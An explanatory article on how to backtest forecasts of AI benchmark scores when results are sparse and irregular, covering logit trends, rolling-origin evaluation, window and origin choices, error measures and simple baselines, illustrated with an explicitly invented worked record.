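# Backtesting forecasts of AI benchmark scores on sparse and irregular records

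## What is being forecast, and why test a forecaster on the past?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics problems, or bugs in real software that a model has to fix. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outside groups publish more. These scores are a large part of the public evidence on how fast AI systems improve. Forecasters extrapolate from them to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two.

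A backtest checks a forecasting method against past data. The tester picks a past date, gives the method only the data available on that date, and compares its forecast with what happened next. Waiting to see whether real forecasts come true is a stricter test, but a two-year forecast takes two years to check, and people have to choose between methods before then. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods on results from 38 language models before choosing one to forecast scores for the start of 2026.

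The forecast origin is the past date at which the tester pretends to stand, and the horizon is the time from then to the date being forecast. In the notation of *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022), a forecast made at origin t for horizon h is a function only of the information available up to t. The simplest such function is the no-change forecast, also called persistence, which assumes that the latest known value stays the same. If the best score on a benchmark was 60% on 1 March 2025, the no-change forecast at a horizon of six months is 60% on 1 September. On a series that wanders at random, with no drift up or down, no other method can beat this forecast except by luck.

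The scores also need care, because they depend on more than the model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats each score as an observation that depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting, the computing budget during the test, the marking procedure and the date. The prompts, tools and control program around a model are its scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change a score substantially. With a deliberately simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

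### Three forecasting targets

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) observed in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecast is of little use unless its target is well specified and people can check it without argument. They cite chess as a success. In 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the trend, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess had a single rating scale that lasted for decades. No AI benchmark has lasted that long, and forecasters have worked with three different targets.

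The first is the frontier score at a future date: the best score on a benchmark by any publicly reported model up to that date. A model belongs to the frontier if no earlier model scored higher. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, treated the same quantity as a sporting record, and split the problem into when the next record will be set and by how much it will beat the last. Unless someone withdraws or corrects a result, a frontier score can only stay the same or rise, so a no-change forecast is either exactly right or too low. For agents, the target must also specify which scaffolds count. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified for agents with their own simple scaffold, and 87% for agents with the best published scaffolds.

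The score of a particular new model is a different target. The forecaster knows which model it is and often has some of its other results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses a handful of a model's known scores to predict the rest. A small, cheap model can score far below the frontier, so a method that forecasts record scores well may be no use for predicting that model's score.

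Some forecasters avoid single benchmarks and instead forecast a capability index, which gives each model one number estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a similar index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An index has no maximum, so a trend can continue after models max out individual benchmarks. However, nobody observes index values directly. Epoch AI fits them all jointly, and a model's value can shift slightly when new results arrive for other models, so a tester has to decide which edition of the index to score forecasts against. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that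 Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their index values implied, and that several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

### The logistic curve and the logit

A straight line fitted to percentage scores can go above 100%, the highest possible score, and so can the prediction interval around it. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) contains a regression across 34 frontier models that predicts the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from the score on SWE-bench Verified. It multiplies the SWE-bench score by 0.513 and adds 46.4, with a 95% prediction interval of 16.2 points either way. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the prediction is 87.4% and the interval extends to 103.6%.

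The common repair is the logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs slowly from 0, steepens in the middle and flattens towards 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the score as a fraction and x can be any number, such as a rescaled release date. The logit transform runs the curve backwards and turns a score into a quantity without limits:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 60% has 0.41, 90% has 2.20 and 95% has 2.94. The step from 90% to 95% is therefore larger in logits (0.75) than the step from 50% to 60% (0.41), although it covers half as many percentage points. This fits the intuition that going from 90% to 95% is hard, since the model must halve its errors. A model line that started at 50% and gained a steady 0.75 logits a year would score about 68%, 82%, 90% and 95% in successive years, so its gains in percentage points would shrink each year.

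Ho and colleagues use the same curve to relate their index to scores. A model's expected score is the logistic function of α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply the score rises. The expected score is 50% when C equals D.

Scores near the ends of the curve are hard to work with. The logit of exactly 0% or 100% is infinite, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos move such scores slightly inwards before transforming them. Random guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test, and errors in a benchmark's answer key can put the true ceiling below 100%, so 0% and 100% are not always the right limits. Near either end, a wide range of capabilities produces almost the same score, so a forecaster who has only scores of 2% or 3% knows very little about when the steep part will begin.

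### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Suppose the frontier score on a new benchmark is 2%, then 4% six months later, and 8% six months after that. An exponential curve that doubles every six months fits all three scores exactly. A logistic curve whose logit rises by 0.725 every six months comes within 0.05 percentage points of each. Eighteen months after the last score, the exponential gives 64% and the logistic 43%. Six months later, they give 128% and 61%. A score can't exceed 100%, so the exponential must eventually fail, but the fit to the first three scores doesn't show which curve is more accurate at eighteen months.

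With so few points, a predictor can easily get a high score for fit. Ho and colleagues tried to predict a model's time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of roughly how long a task takes a person if the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. They judged fit by R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect. Their index, built from 38 benchmarks, reached 0.85. Scores on the single benchmark FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the small number of points. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few to test as predictors.

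Statistical significance doesn't guarantee a precise forecast either. The GPQA regression has a correlation of 0.72, and the odds of getting one that strong by chance are below one in a million, but a forecast from it still has an interval 32 points wide.

Plots can also mislead. Hewamalage and colleagues show that if a forecaster updates the no-change forecast at every step and plots it beside the outcomes, the two lines look very close, because the forecast line is the outcome line shifted one step later. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the forecast error is the vertical gap.

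A series can also change in ways its past does not reveal, which *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of combined forecasts, gives as a reason to test on data not used in the fit. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their index from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underpredicted the following year's models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just after that date. Ho and colleagues chose the date because it was unfavourable, so the miss is weak evidence of the usual size of error. But it illustrates a kind of error that no statistic computed from the earlier data could have detected.

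### Why random splits fail

The standard precaution in machine learning is to hold some data back. A researcher shuffles the data, fits the method on most of it and tests it on the rest, often rotating the portions so that every item is used once for testing. Shuffling doesn't test forecasting, because the training portion will include models released after the ones whose scores the method has to predict. Hewamalage and colleagues describe this as the different task of filling in missing values.

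Suppose the frontier score was 40% in January and 60% in September, and the shuffle hides the value for May. Since a frontier score cannot fall, the May value must lie between 40% and 60%, and a guess of 50% cannot miss by more than 10 points. A forecaster in January would have known the lower bound but not the upper one. Relying on the September score is leakage, which means using information that did not exist at the forecast origin.

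Testing on a random split can also lead to choosing the wrong method. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compared methods that learn from other models' answers to estimate a model's full score from a tenth of the questions. When the training models came from the weakest 50% or 70% and the test models from the strongest 30%, all but one of the methods did worse than a plain average over randomly chosen questions. The exception, AIPW, was well behind the others under an ordinary random split. The experiment divided models by strength, not date, but a forecaster of frontier scores also has to predict results for models stronger than any in the training data.

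The case for shuffling has some force when records are short. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that tests in time order use data less efficiently and may not be feasible when there is little of it. Hewamalage and colleagues add that shuffling is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value from a fixed number of preceding ones, provided their errors are uncorrelated. Benchmark forecasters mostly fit trends to release dates, so this exception does not help them much.

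Shuffling is also the right test when the task is to fill in missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores at random to see how well their method recovers unreported results for models already in their table. For new releases, they instead predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only models released before it and a few of its own scores.

### How thin the record is

AI benchmark scores are reported at irregular intervals by different sources, and bad results may go unpublished. Economists who backtest unemployment forecasts, by contrast, have a figure for every month from one agency, published whether the news is good or bad.

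Results arrive when companies release models, and releases often cluster together. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* included 34 models from ten labs by its cutoff in March 2026, then five more from April. Those five are hardly separate tests of a trend forecast, since they all reflect much the same state of the field.

Most releases do not set a record. None of the 435 benchmark series that Erdil and Sevilla collected had more than 13 improvements on the first result. Pimpale and colleagues divided their 38 models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. They scored the full methods only on models that had reached the frontier, and needed a rule for groups with no such model. They warn that this makes the errors noisy.

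A benchmark may also stop being informative before a trend has had time to show. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably separate them. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the likely measurement error, and rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was already 43%. The exact count is uncertain because it depends on a formula that deliberately plays down the size of large test sets. When they used the full size, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band on a five-band scale, though the order from most to least saturated barely changed. The formula also counts closely grouped scores at any level as saturation, so some of the 29 may be benchmarks on which models are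 stuck below the ceiling.

Each lab chooses which tests to report. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports from major developers. Labs themselves supply most frontier scores, and according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, independent checks follow weeks to months later. Epoch AI runs its own tests partly because developers may pick results that make a model look good. The combined table of models and benchmarks is mostly empty. Even after Ho and colleagues excluded models with fewer than four benchmark results, they had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the possible pairs.

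The gaps are worse for methods that need two kinds of measurement on the same model. Of the 62 notable systems Costa assembled, seven had both an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to build the model) and a METR time horizon. The 35 systems whose makers had released the weights, the numbers that define the model, all had compute estimates but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. Costa selected the systems and does not offer them as a census, but the pattern follows what companies choose to disclose. A forecaster who drops the incomplete cases is left with seven closed models, none from 2026.

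## How does rolling-origin evaluation work when results arrive at irregular dates?

A backtest from a single forecast origin produces only one forecast for each horizon, so the timing of that origin can distort the measured accuracy. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, calls this fixed-origin evaluation and warns that an outlier or a sudden change of level can make a poor method beat a better one. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the backtest from successive origins and refits the method at each. Tashman (2000) concluded that rolling origins, refitting and multiple test periods all make tests on a single series more efficient and reliable. Tashman also complained that researchers had not formally analysed such choices, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate or compare.

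The main choices are the size of the test set, the forecast horizon, the step between origins, and how much history to train on. When data arrive at regular intervals, their frequency determines many of these choices. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) uses daily and weekly series, whose frequency determines both the horizon and how often a business reviews its forecasts. Benchmark results have no fixed frequency, so the tester has to make these choices.

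### The procedure

For a frontier score on one benchmark, the steps are these:

1. Before looking at any errors, fix the horizon, the rule for placing origins, the minimum amount of training data, and what to do about periods without results.
2. Go to the earliest origin with enough data behind it.
3. Cut the record there, and discard every result that became public later.
4. Recompute the frontier from what remains, along with anything else estimated from the data, such as a capability index.
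5. Refit the method from scratch.
6. Forecast the frontier score one horizon ahead, and make the no-change forecast from the same data.
7. Look up the frontier score on the target date and record both errors.
8. Move to the next origin and repeat from step 3, until the target date would fall beyond the end of the record.

The tester then averages the errors separately for each horizon, because distant forecasts are usually worse. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, shows this with 1,000 days of Google's share price. The error of the no-change forecast grows as the horizon lengthens from one trading day to eight.

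For a single benchmark, step 4 is mostly a safeguard, since later releases can't change an earlier record. It matters more for an index, whose past values can shift. When Pimpale and colleagues tested an index built from several benchmarks, they recalculated its weights at each origin from the data available by then.

Tashman calls step 5 recalibration. He distinguishes it from updating, where the tester feeds new data into a method but keeps its old coefficients. Updating saves time when a model takes hours to train, but refitting a line through six points takes almost no time.

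Some specialists have instead favoured cross-validation, which rotates the test portion of the data. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six ways of choosing between forecasting methods. They found that cross-validation led to more robust choices than testing on the end of each series, and that its theoretical flaws did no practical harm. They recommended a blocked version, which keeps neighbouring observations together instead of shuffling them. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, studied 62 real series and found that cross-validation can work on stationary series, whose statistical properties stay constant, but that tests in time order gave the most accurate error estimates when those properties drifted. A frontier score drifts upwards by construction, so the 2019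 study is the better guide here.

### A worked example

The following record is invented. It lists every public result on an imaginary benchmark, and no others appear before the end of month 24.

| Month | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 24% | 22% | 35% | 33% | 41% | 55% | 62% | 60% | 74% |
| Sets a record? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

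The method under test fits a straight line to the logits of the record-setting scores and extends it six months. The origins are months 6, 12 and 18.

At month 12 the tester can see six results, of which four are frontier points. Their average month is 4.5 and their average logit is −0.880. The usual least-squares line passes through that average point, and its slope comes from the distances on either side of it:

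| Month t | Score | Logit y | t − 4.5 | (t − 4.5)² | (t − 4.5) × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −1.386 | −4.5 | 20.25 | 6.238 |
| 2 | 24% | −1.153 | −2.5 | 6.25 | 2.882 |
| 7 | 35% | −0.619 | 2.5 | 6.25 | −1.548 |
| 9 | 41% | −0.364 | 4.5 | 20.25 | −1.638 |
| Sum | | | | 53.00 | 5.934 |

The slope is 5.934 / 53 = 0.112 logits a month. Month 18 is 13.5 months after the average month, so the forecast logit is

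−0.880 + 0.112 × 13.5 = 0.632

and the logistic curve turns this back into a score:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.632)) = 65.3%

The frontier score in month 18 is 62%, set in month 16, so the forecast is 3.3 points too high. The same procedure at the other two origins completes the backtest:

| Origin | Frontier points | Target month | Line's forecast | Outcome | Line's miss | No-change forecast | No-change miss |
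|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 50.4% | 41% | 9.4 too high | 24% | 17 too low |
| 12 | 4 | 18 | 65.3% | 62% | 3.3 too high | 41% | 21 too low |
| 18 | 6 | 24 | 78.6% | 74% | 4.6 too high | 62% | 12 too low |

The line misses by 5.8 points on average and the no-change forecast by 16.7.

The month-12 line comes within half a percentage point of all four scores it was fitted to, but its forecast misses by more than three percentage points. On long records, the gap between fitting error and forecast error can be tiny. In an example with the Dow Jones share index, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos get a typical error of 22.5 index points from the fit and 22.7 from rolling one-day forecasts. Their method estimates one number from hundreds of days, whereas the month-12 line requires estimating two numbers from four scores and extends well past the last score.

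All three of the line's forecasts are too high, partly because the frontier score rises only when a model sets a record and stays flat until the next one. A line fitted to the records passes through the start of each flat stretch and runs above the rest of it. In month 12 the line is already at 49%, although the frontier score is known to be 41%. Fitting the line to the frontier score in every month instead would lower the forecast for month 18 to 58.6%, which is 3.4 points too low. Neither choice is obviously right, but a tester who sees errors all in one direction should check for this effect before concluding that progress has slowed.

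### Expanding and sliding windows

The example uses an expanding window, so each refit includes every result from month 0 onwards. A sliding window keeps a fixed length of recent history and drops older results as the origin advances. *Improving forecast accuracy by combining recursive and rolling forecasts* treats the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. (Economists often call expanding windows recursive and sliding ones rolling, although both move the origin.) If the trend has changed, old data bias the fit towards the earlier pace, but if it hasn't, dropping them only makes the estimate noisier. In the paper's simulations and economic examples, the expanding window was often hard to beat, and where improvement was possible, some blend of the two often achieved it.

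The expanding window suits short records better, and most practitioners prefer it for them, according to *The cost of ensembling*. In the invented record, a twelve-month sliding window at month 18 keeps four frontier points and gives a forecast of 78.9%, almost the same as the expanding window's 78.6%. A six-month window keeps only the scores from months 15 and 16. These happen to be seven points apart, so the line through them reaches 94.3% by month 24, which is more than 20 points off. At month 6, a six-month window contains only one frontier point, which is too few to fit a line.

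One reason to use a sliding window for AI benchmarks is that the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 may have changed the pace of progress, making earlier results a poor guide. A tester can compare sliding and expanding windows, but a short record may contain only one such change, which is weak evidence for either choice. *Greykite* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends the window that best matches how people will use the method. By that standard, the backtest should use an expanding window if the eventual forecast will use every result since the benchmark appeared.

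When results arrive at uneven intervals, the tester has to choose whether the window covers a fixed length of time or a fixed number of frontier points. A twelve-month window holds many points in a busy year and few in a quiet one, while a window of the last four frontier points may cover six months or two years. The tester also has to compute the frontier from the full history before applying the window. Otherwise, a window starting in month 8 of the invented record would make that month's 33% a frontier point, although another model had reached 35% in month 7.

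### Where to put the origins

The tester can place origins at regular calendar dates, such as the start of every month, quarter or year. This gives periods with few results as much weight as periods with many, and it suits someone who will need forecasts on a schedule. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tests both yearly and monthly periods, and for each period the forecaster sees only evaluations from earlier ones. Compared with the average of all past scores, the no-change forecast reduced the average error by about a third with yearly periods and by about a fifth with monthly ones. Changing the period also changed the horizon, so the difference can't be attributed to the spacing of the origins alone.

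Placing a forecast origin at each new result uses every change in the data once, but it gives more weight to busy periods and to labs that release many models. If a lab publishes results for three sizes of a model on one day, those results should share one origin. Otherwise the tester would use the first two results to forecast the third.

The tester can also move the origin after a fixed number of models, such as three or ten. Pimpale and colleagues did this with four roughly equal groups. Each test then uses a similar number of models, but the groups cover different lengths of time. If the tester scores the method on the whole next group, the results combine errors from short and long horizons, in a mix that changes from group to group.

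The invented record shows how much the choice of origins can matter. The table varies only the origins and keeps the method, expanding window and six-month horizon fixed. Each origin needs at least two frontier points.

| Rule for origins | Origins (month) | Forecasts | Line's average miss | No-change average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 6, 12, 18 | 3 | 5.8 | 16.7 |
| Every month from month 6 | 6 to 18 | 13 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
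| At each release | 2, 3, 7, 8, 9, 15, 16, 17 | 8 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| After every third result | 3, 9, 17 | 3 | 1.9 | 14.3 |

The line's average miss is always smaller than the no-change forecast's, ranging from about an eighth of it to nearly three-quarters. Origins at releases favor the no-change forecast because they often fall just after a new record, when the latest known value is recent. The six-monthly origins fall before the bursts of results in months 7 to 9 and months 15 to 17, so the no-change forecast misses both jumps completely.

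Errors from single origins are more erratic still. The line misses by 12.7 points from month 8 but by only 2.3 from month 9. The method hardly changes between these origins, but the target moves from month 14, just before a new top score, to month 15, when that score arrives. A tester who used only month 16 as the origin would find the no-change forecast perfect and the line 12.6 points too high. Some of these swings are bigger than a longer record would produce, since the example has only ten invented results. But real benchmark records are often just as short, and a tester who tried several rules could pick the one that made a favoured method look best. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this, and also reporting results under a second rule shows how much they depend on the choice.

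The thirteen forecasts from monthly origins are much less informative than thirteen separate tests, although monthly origins look like the best compromise in the table because they don't depend on a lucky starting month. No model sets a record between months 9 and 15, so the six origins from month 9 to month 14 all extend the same line to successive months. The test periods also overlap. *Expanding window approach*, a guide to forecasting software, avoids overlap by skipping 17 of every 18 monthly origins when the horizon is 18 months. The same rule leaves three origins, six months apart, in the invented record.

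For evenly spaced origins, the number of forecasts is

N = ⌊(E − h − m) / s⌋ + 1

where E is the last month for which the record is complete, h is the horizon, m is the first permitted origin, s is the step, and the brackets mean rounding down. With E = 24 and the other three all equal to 6, N is 3. Doubling the horizon to a year leaves two forecasts, and their test periods overlap by six months.

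### How often do scores advance?

A sensible step size depends on how often new information arrives. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how often labs beat their own best scores, to set a realistic reporting delay for a simulation of AI labs, evaluators and customers. They used results from Epoch AI's archive for eight labs and 20 benchmarks. For each pair of lab and benchmark, they calculated the gaps between the dates on which the lab's best score rose. Of these pairs, 93 had at least two advances.

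They took each lab's median gap within a category of benchmarks, then the median across labs. The result was between 2.5 months, for reasoning benchmarks, and 3.3 months, for a composite index. Individual labs differed more:

| Lab | Advances | Median gap (months) | Mean gap (months) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 127 | 2.57 | 4.39 | 4.92 |
| Anthropic | 117 | 2.88 | 3.08 | 1.14 |
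| xAI | 23 | 3.03 | 2.94 | 0.59 |
| Google | 74 | 3.58 | 3.86 | 1.43 |
| Meta | 47 | 4.75 | 5.21 | 3.30 |

OpenAI has the shortest median gap but the second-longest mean, because some of its gaps are very long. A forecaster who assumed an advance every two and a half months would often be wrong. Meta's longer median may partly reflect thin coverage, since Meta appears on only nine of the 20 benchmarks.

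These gaps are only a rough guide to how often a frontier score will change. They describe benchmarks in their active years. Dave and colleagues cut off three saturated benchmarks at the date of their last overall record, since later results could barely improve. They also dropped four benchmarks whose entries arrive too often to reflect major releases, because of resubmissions, minor variants or continual updates. A lab's own record is also not necessarily a frontier record, since a lab can improve on its previous best and still trail a rival. Several labs taking turns can also move the frontier faster than any one of them.

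Quarterly origins seem to be a reasonable default for following one lab's scores. Monthly origins would mostly repeat the previous month's data, and yearly origins would skip several advances at a time.

### Horizons in months or in releases

Standard software measures the forecast horizon in observations. Hyndman's *tsCV* documents a widely used function that compares the forecast made at observation t with the outcome at observation t + h. For monthly sales, one step is a month. If a tester enters benchmark results in order of release, one step is the time until the next result, which could be two weeks or eight months, and the software gives no warning.

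A horizon counted in releases can be useful to someone who wants to know how good a lab's next model will be, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. At the median gaps above, two advances take OpenAI about five months and Meta about nine and a half. Averaging across labs would therefore mix forecasts of very different lengths.

Testing a method on the next frontier score, whenever it arrives, assumes that the forecaster knows the date in advance. Suppose the tester of the invented record uses the line to predict the next frontier score instead of the score in six months. From months 6, 12 and 18, the next frontier scores arrive in months 7, 15 and 23, and the line misses them by 1.2, 2.3 and 2.7 points, compared with 9.4, 3.3 and 4.6 in the earlier test. Some of the improvement comes from the shorter horizons of one, three and five months. The rest comes from giving the method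 the date of each new score, which no forecaster knew at the time. The test therefore measures how well the line predicts how high a new frontier score will be once its date is known. To forecast the frontier in month 18, a forecaster in month 12 would also have to predict whether a new frontier score would arrive by then.

For most decisions, months are a better unit than releases. A company or government planning for next January needs to know what AI systems will do then, however many releases come first. This matches Greykite's general advice to make each test period as long as the horizon the forecaster cares about.

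### Periods with no results

If records arrived at random, at an average rate of one every three months, 37% of three-month test windows and 14% of six-month windows would contain no records. Releases that cluster leave more windows empty at the same average rate.

How to handle a window with no new results depends on the forecast target. If the target is the score of a new model and no lab releases one, the forecast cannot be evaluated. If the target is the frontier on a given date, the standing record serves as the outcome. Leaving out empty windows when evaluating frontier forecasts would remove the periods when progress paused, which are when the no-change forecast is exactly right and trend lines are most likely to be too high.

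In the invented record, no model sets a new high score in the six months after the origin at month 16. When each release is an origin, leaving out that window cuts the line's average miss from 6.6 points to 5.8 and raises the no-change forecast's from 9.1 to 10.4. Pimpale and colleagues left out any group of models that contained no frontier point. That suits their target, but the resulting errors don't show how a method performs when progress stalls.

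An empty window is also different from a missing score. If a lab released a model but didn't report its score, the true frontier may have moved without anyone outside the lab knowing. The tester should record whether the window was empty or a score was missing.

### How much data to require before the first forecast

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos leave the earliest observations out of the test set, because a method can't forecast reliably from a very small training set. The *Expanding window approach* guide, for software that handles regular series, starts with a training set of 120 monthly observations, or ten years. Few AI benchmarks stay useful for that long, so their backtests have to start with far fewer observations, and the early forecasts will be unreliable.

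The forecast made at month 6 of the invented record is fragile because it depends on only two frontier points, 20% and 24%, and a line fits any two points perfectly. If the second score had been 23%, the forecast for month 12 would have been 42.1% instead of 50.4%. If it had been 25%, the forecast would have been 58.4%. A different prompt could easily change the score by one point, which would move the forecast by about eight points. By month 12 there are four frontier points, and changing the same 24% to 23% moves the forecast by only half a point.

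Requiring three frontier points would exclude month 6 and cut the line's average miss from 5.8 points to 3.9, but it would leave only two forecasts. A stricter minimum makes every method look more reliable than it would have been early in a benchmark's life, when forecasters may most want help. If users will apply the method to new benchmarks, the tester should include the early origins and report their errors separately.

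A tester comparing methods should use the same origins for all of them. A curve that also estimates the benchmark's ceiling has three quantities to fit and needs at least three points, while the no-change forecast needs one. If each method began as soon as it could, only the simpler one would be scored on the earliest forecasts, which are the hardest. The minimum data required for an origin should cover time span as well as number of points, because four records set within a single month give almost no information about the pace of progress over a year. A tester might require at least four frontier points spread over at least six months. In the invented record, month 9 is the first origin that qualifies.

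## How should the errors be scored, and against which simple forecasts?

In the six-monthly backtest of the invented record, the logit line missed by 9.4, 3.3 and 4.6 points. To compare it with other methods, the tester has to reduce these errors to one number, and the three usual formulas give different answers.

| Measure | How to compute it | Logit line | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
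| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average the misses, ignoring their direction | 5.8 | 16.7 |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Square the misses, average them, take the square root | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| Median absolute error | Take the middle miss, ignoring direction | 4.6 | 17.0 |

Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight. The line's 9.4-point miss, from the origin with only two frontier points, makes up 54% of its total absolute error and 73% of its total squared error. The median error does not reflect the size of the worst miss.

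The best forecast also depends on the error measure. As Hewamalage and colleagues explain, the mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. Suppose the frontier stands at 62%, with a 60% chance that no model beats it in the next three months and a 40% chance that one reaches 75%. The median outcome is 62%, so the best forecast under MAE is no change. The best forecast under RMSE is the mean, 67.2%, even though the frontier cannot end up there. Over many such cases, a forecaster who always predicts no change would have a median absolute error of zero, because more than half of the errors would be zero.

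MAE is a reasonable default for frontier scores because it is in percentage points and one bad origin can't dominate it as easily as it can dominate RMSE. RMSE makes sense if one miss of 20 points would do more harm than four misses of 5 points each. Hewamalage and colleagues cite evidence that the measures mostly agree on the best method when samples are large, but benchmark backtests seldom have large samples.

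### Five points at 50% and five points at 95%

A forecast of 55% when the outcome is 50% misses by five points, and so does a forecast of 95% when the outcome is 90%. On the logit scale, the second miss is much larger (0.75 against 0.20) because the model fails twice as many tasks as forecast. At the invented line's pace of 0.112 logits a month, the first miss equals about two months of progress and the second about seven.

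Percentage errors don't solve this, because they depend on whether the benchmark reports successes or failures. The second miss is 5.6% of the success rate but 50% of the failure rate, whereas in logits it is 0.75 for both.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case for scoring epidemic forecasts on a logarithmic scale. If case numbers grow exponentially, the error in the logarithm is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the elapsed time. Similarly, for a logistic curve, if the forecast and the outcome start from the same score, the logit error is the error in the monthly pace multiplied by the horizon. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the rankings changed, and models that had missed the start of an upswing fared worse. Logit scoring would likewise give more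 weight to errors near the bottom and top of a benchmark's scale.

Scores near 0% or 100% are the noisiest on the logit scale. On a test of 200 questions, one more correct answer adds 0.02 logits at 50% and 0.70 at 99%. The tester also has to choose how far to move a perfect score inwards, since its logit is infinite. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, moves scores of 0 and 1 inwards by 0.001 before fitting its measure of capability. If a tester did the same when scoring a forecast of 97% against an outcome of 100%, the error would be 3.4 logits. With an adjustment of 0.01 it would be 1.1, so this arbitrary choice could decide which forecasting method scores best.

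Some benchmarks don't have a ceiling of 1. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, a score of 1 matches the human expert baseline, and Pimpale and colleagues capped their curve at 1.67. The tester should set such limits before looking at the errors.

Bosse and colleagues recommend using transformed scores alongside ordinary ones, which seems right here too. The choice hardly matters in the invented record, because the outcomes lie between 41% and 74%. The logit line misses by an average of 0.26 logits and the no-change forecast by 0.73, almost the same ratio as in percentage points.

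### Scaled errors

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) for comparing forecasts of series measured in different units. MASE divides a method's average miss by the average size of the change from one observation to the next in the training data. A value below 1 means the method's average miss is smaller than that average change.

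When results arrive irregularly, "one step" has no fixed meaning, so the same forecast can look good or bad depending on how the tester lays out the record. At month 12 of the invented record, the rises between the four frontier points are 4, 11 and 6 points, an average of 7. Dividing the line's 3.3-point miss by 7 gives a scaled error of 0.47. If the tester instead enters the frontier score for every month, it rises by 21 points over 12 steps, an average of 1.75, and the scaled error becomes 1.9.

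Hewamalage and colleagues point out that even on regular series, a one-step denominator is unfair to forecasts several steps ahead, because one step is easier to predict. They propose computing the denominator at the forecast's own horizon. The average six-month change in the monthly frontier up to month 12 is 14 points, which gives a scaled error of 0.23. But a benchmark that has been stuck at 2% since its launch has a denominator of zero at any horizon.

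Most benchmark scores are already percentages, so scaling the errors is less necessary than it is for sales of different products. Scaling is more useful for comparing errors on a percentage with errors on an index or a rating.

### Which simple forecasts to beat

A miss of 5.8 points is impressive if the frontier moved by 40 points and poor if it moved by two. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, makes testing against reasonable alternatives the basis of evaluation. For frontier scores, three simple forecasts cover most of what a more elaborate method might claim to improve on:

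- The no-change forecast tests whether the method can predict progress at all.
- A straight line in raw score tests whether it does better than assuming a steady number of points a month.
- A straight line in logit tests whether it adds anything to an S-shaped trend.

In the invented record, the third of these is the method under test. Fitting a raw-score line to the same frontier points gives:

| Origin | Outcome six months later | No change | Line in raw score | Line in logit |
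|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41% | 24% | 44.0% | 50.4% |
| 12 | 62% | 41% | 61.1% | 65.3% |
| 18 | 74% | 62% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| Average miss | | 16.7 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

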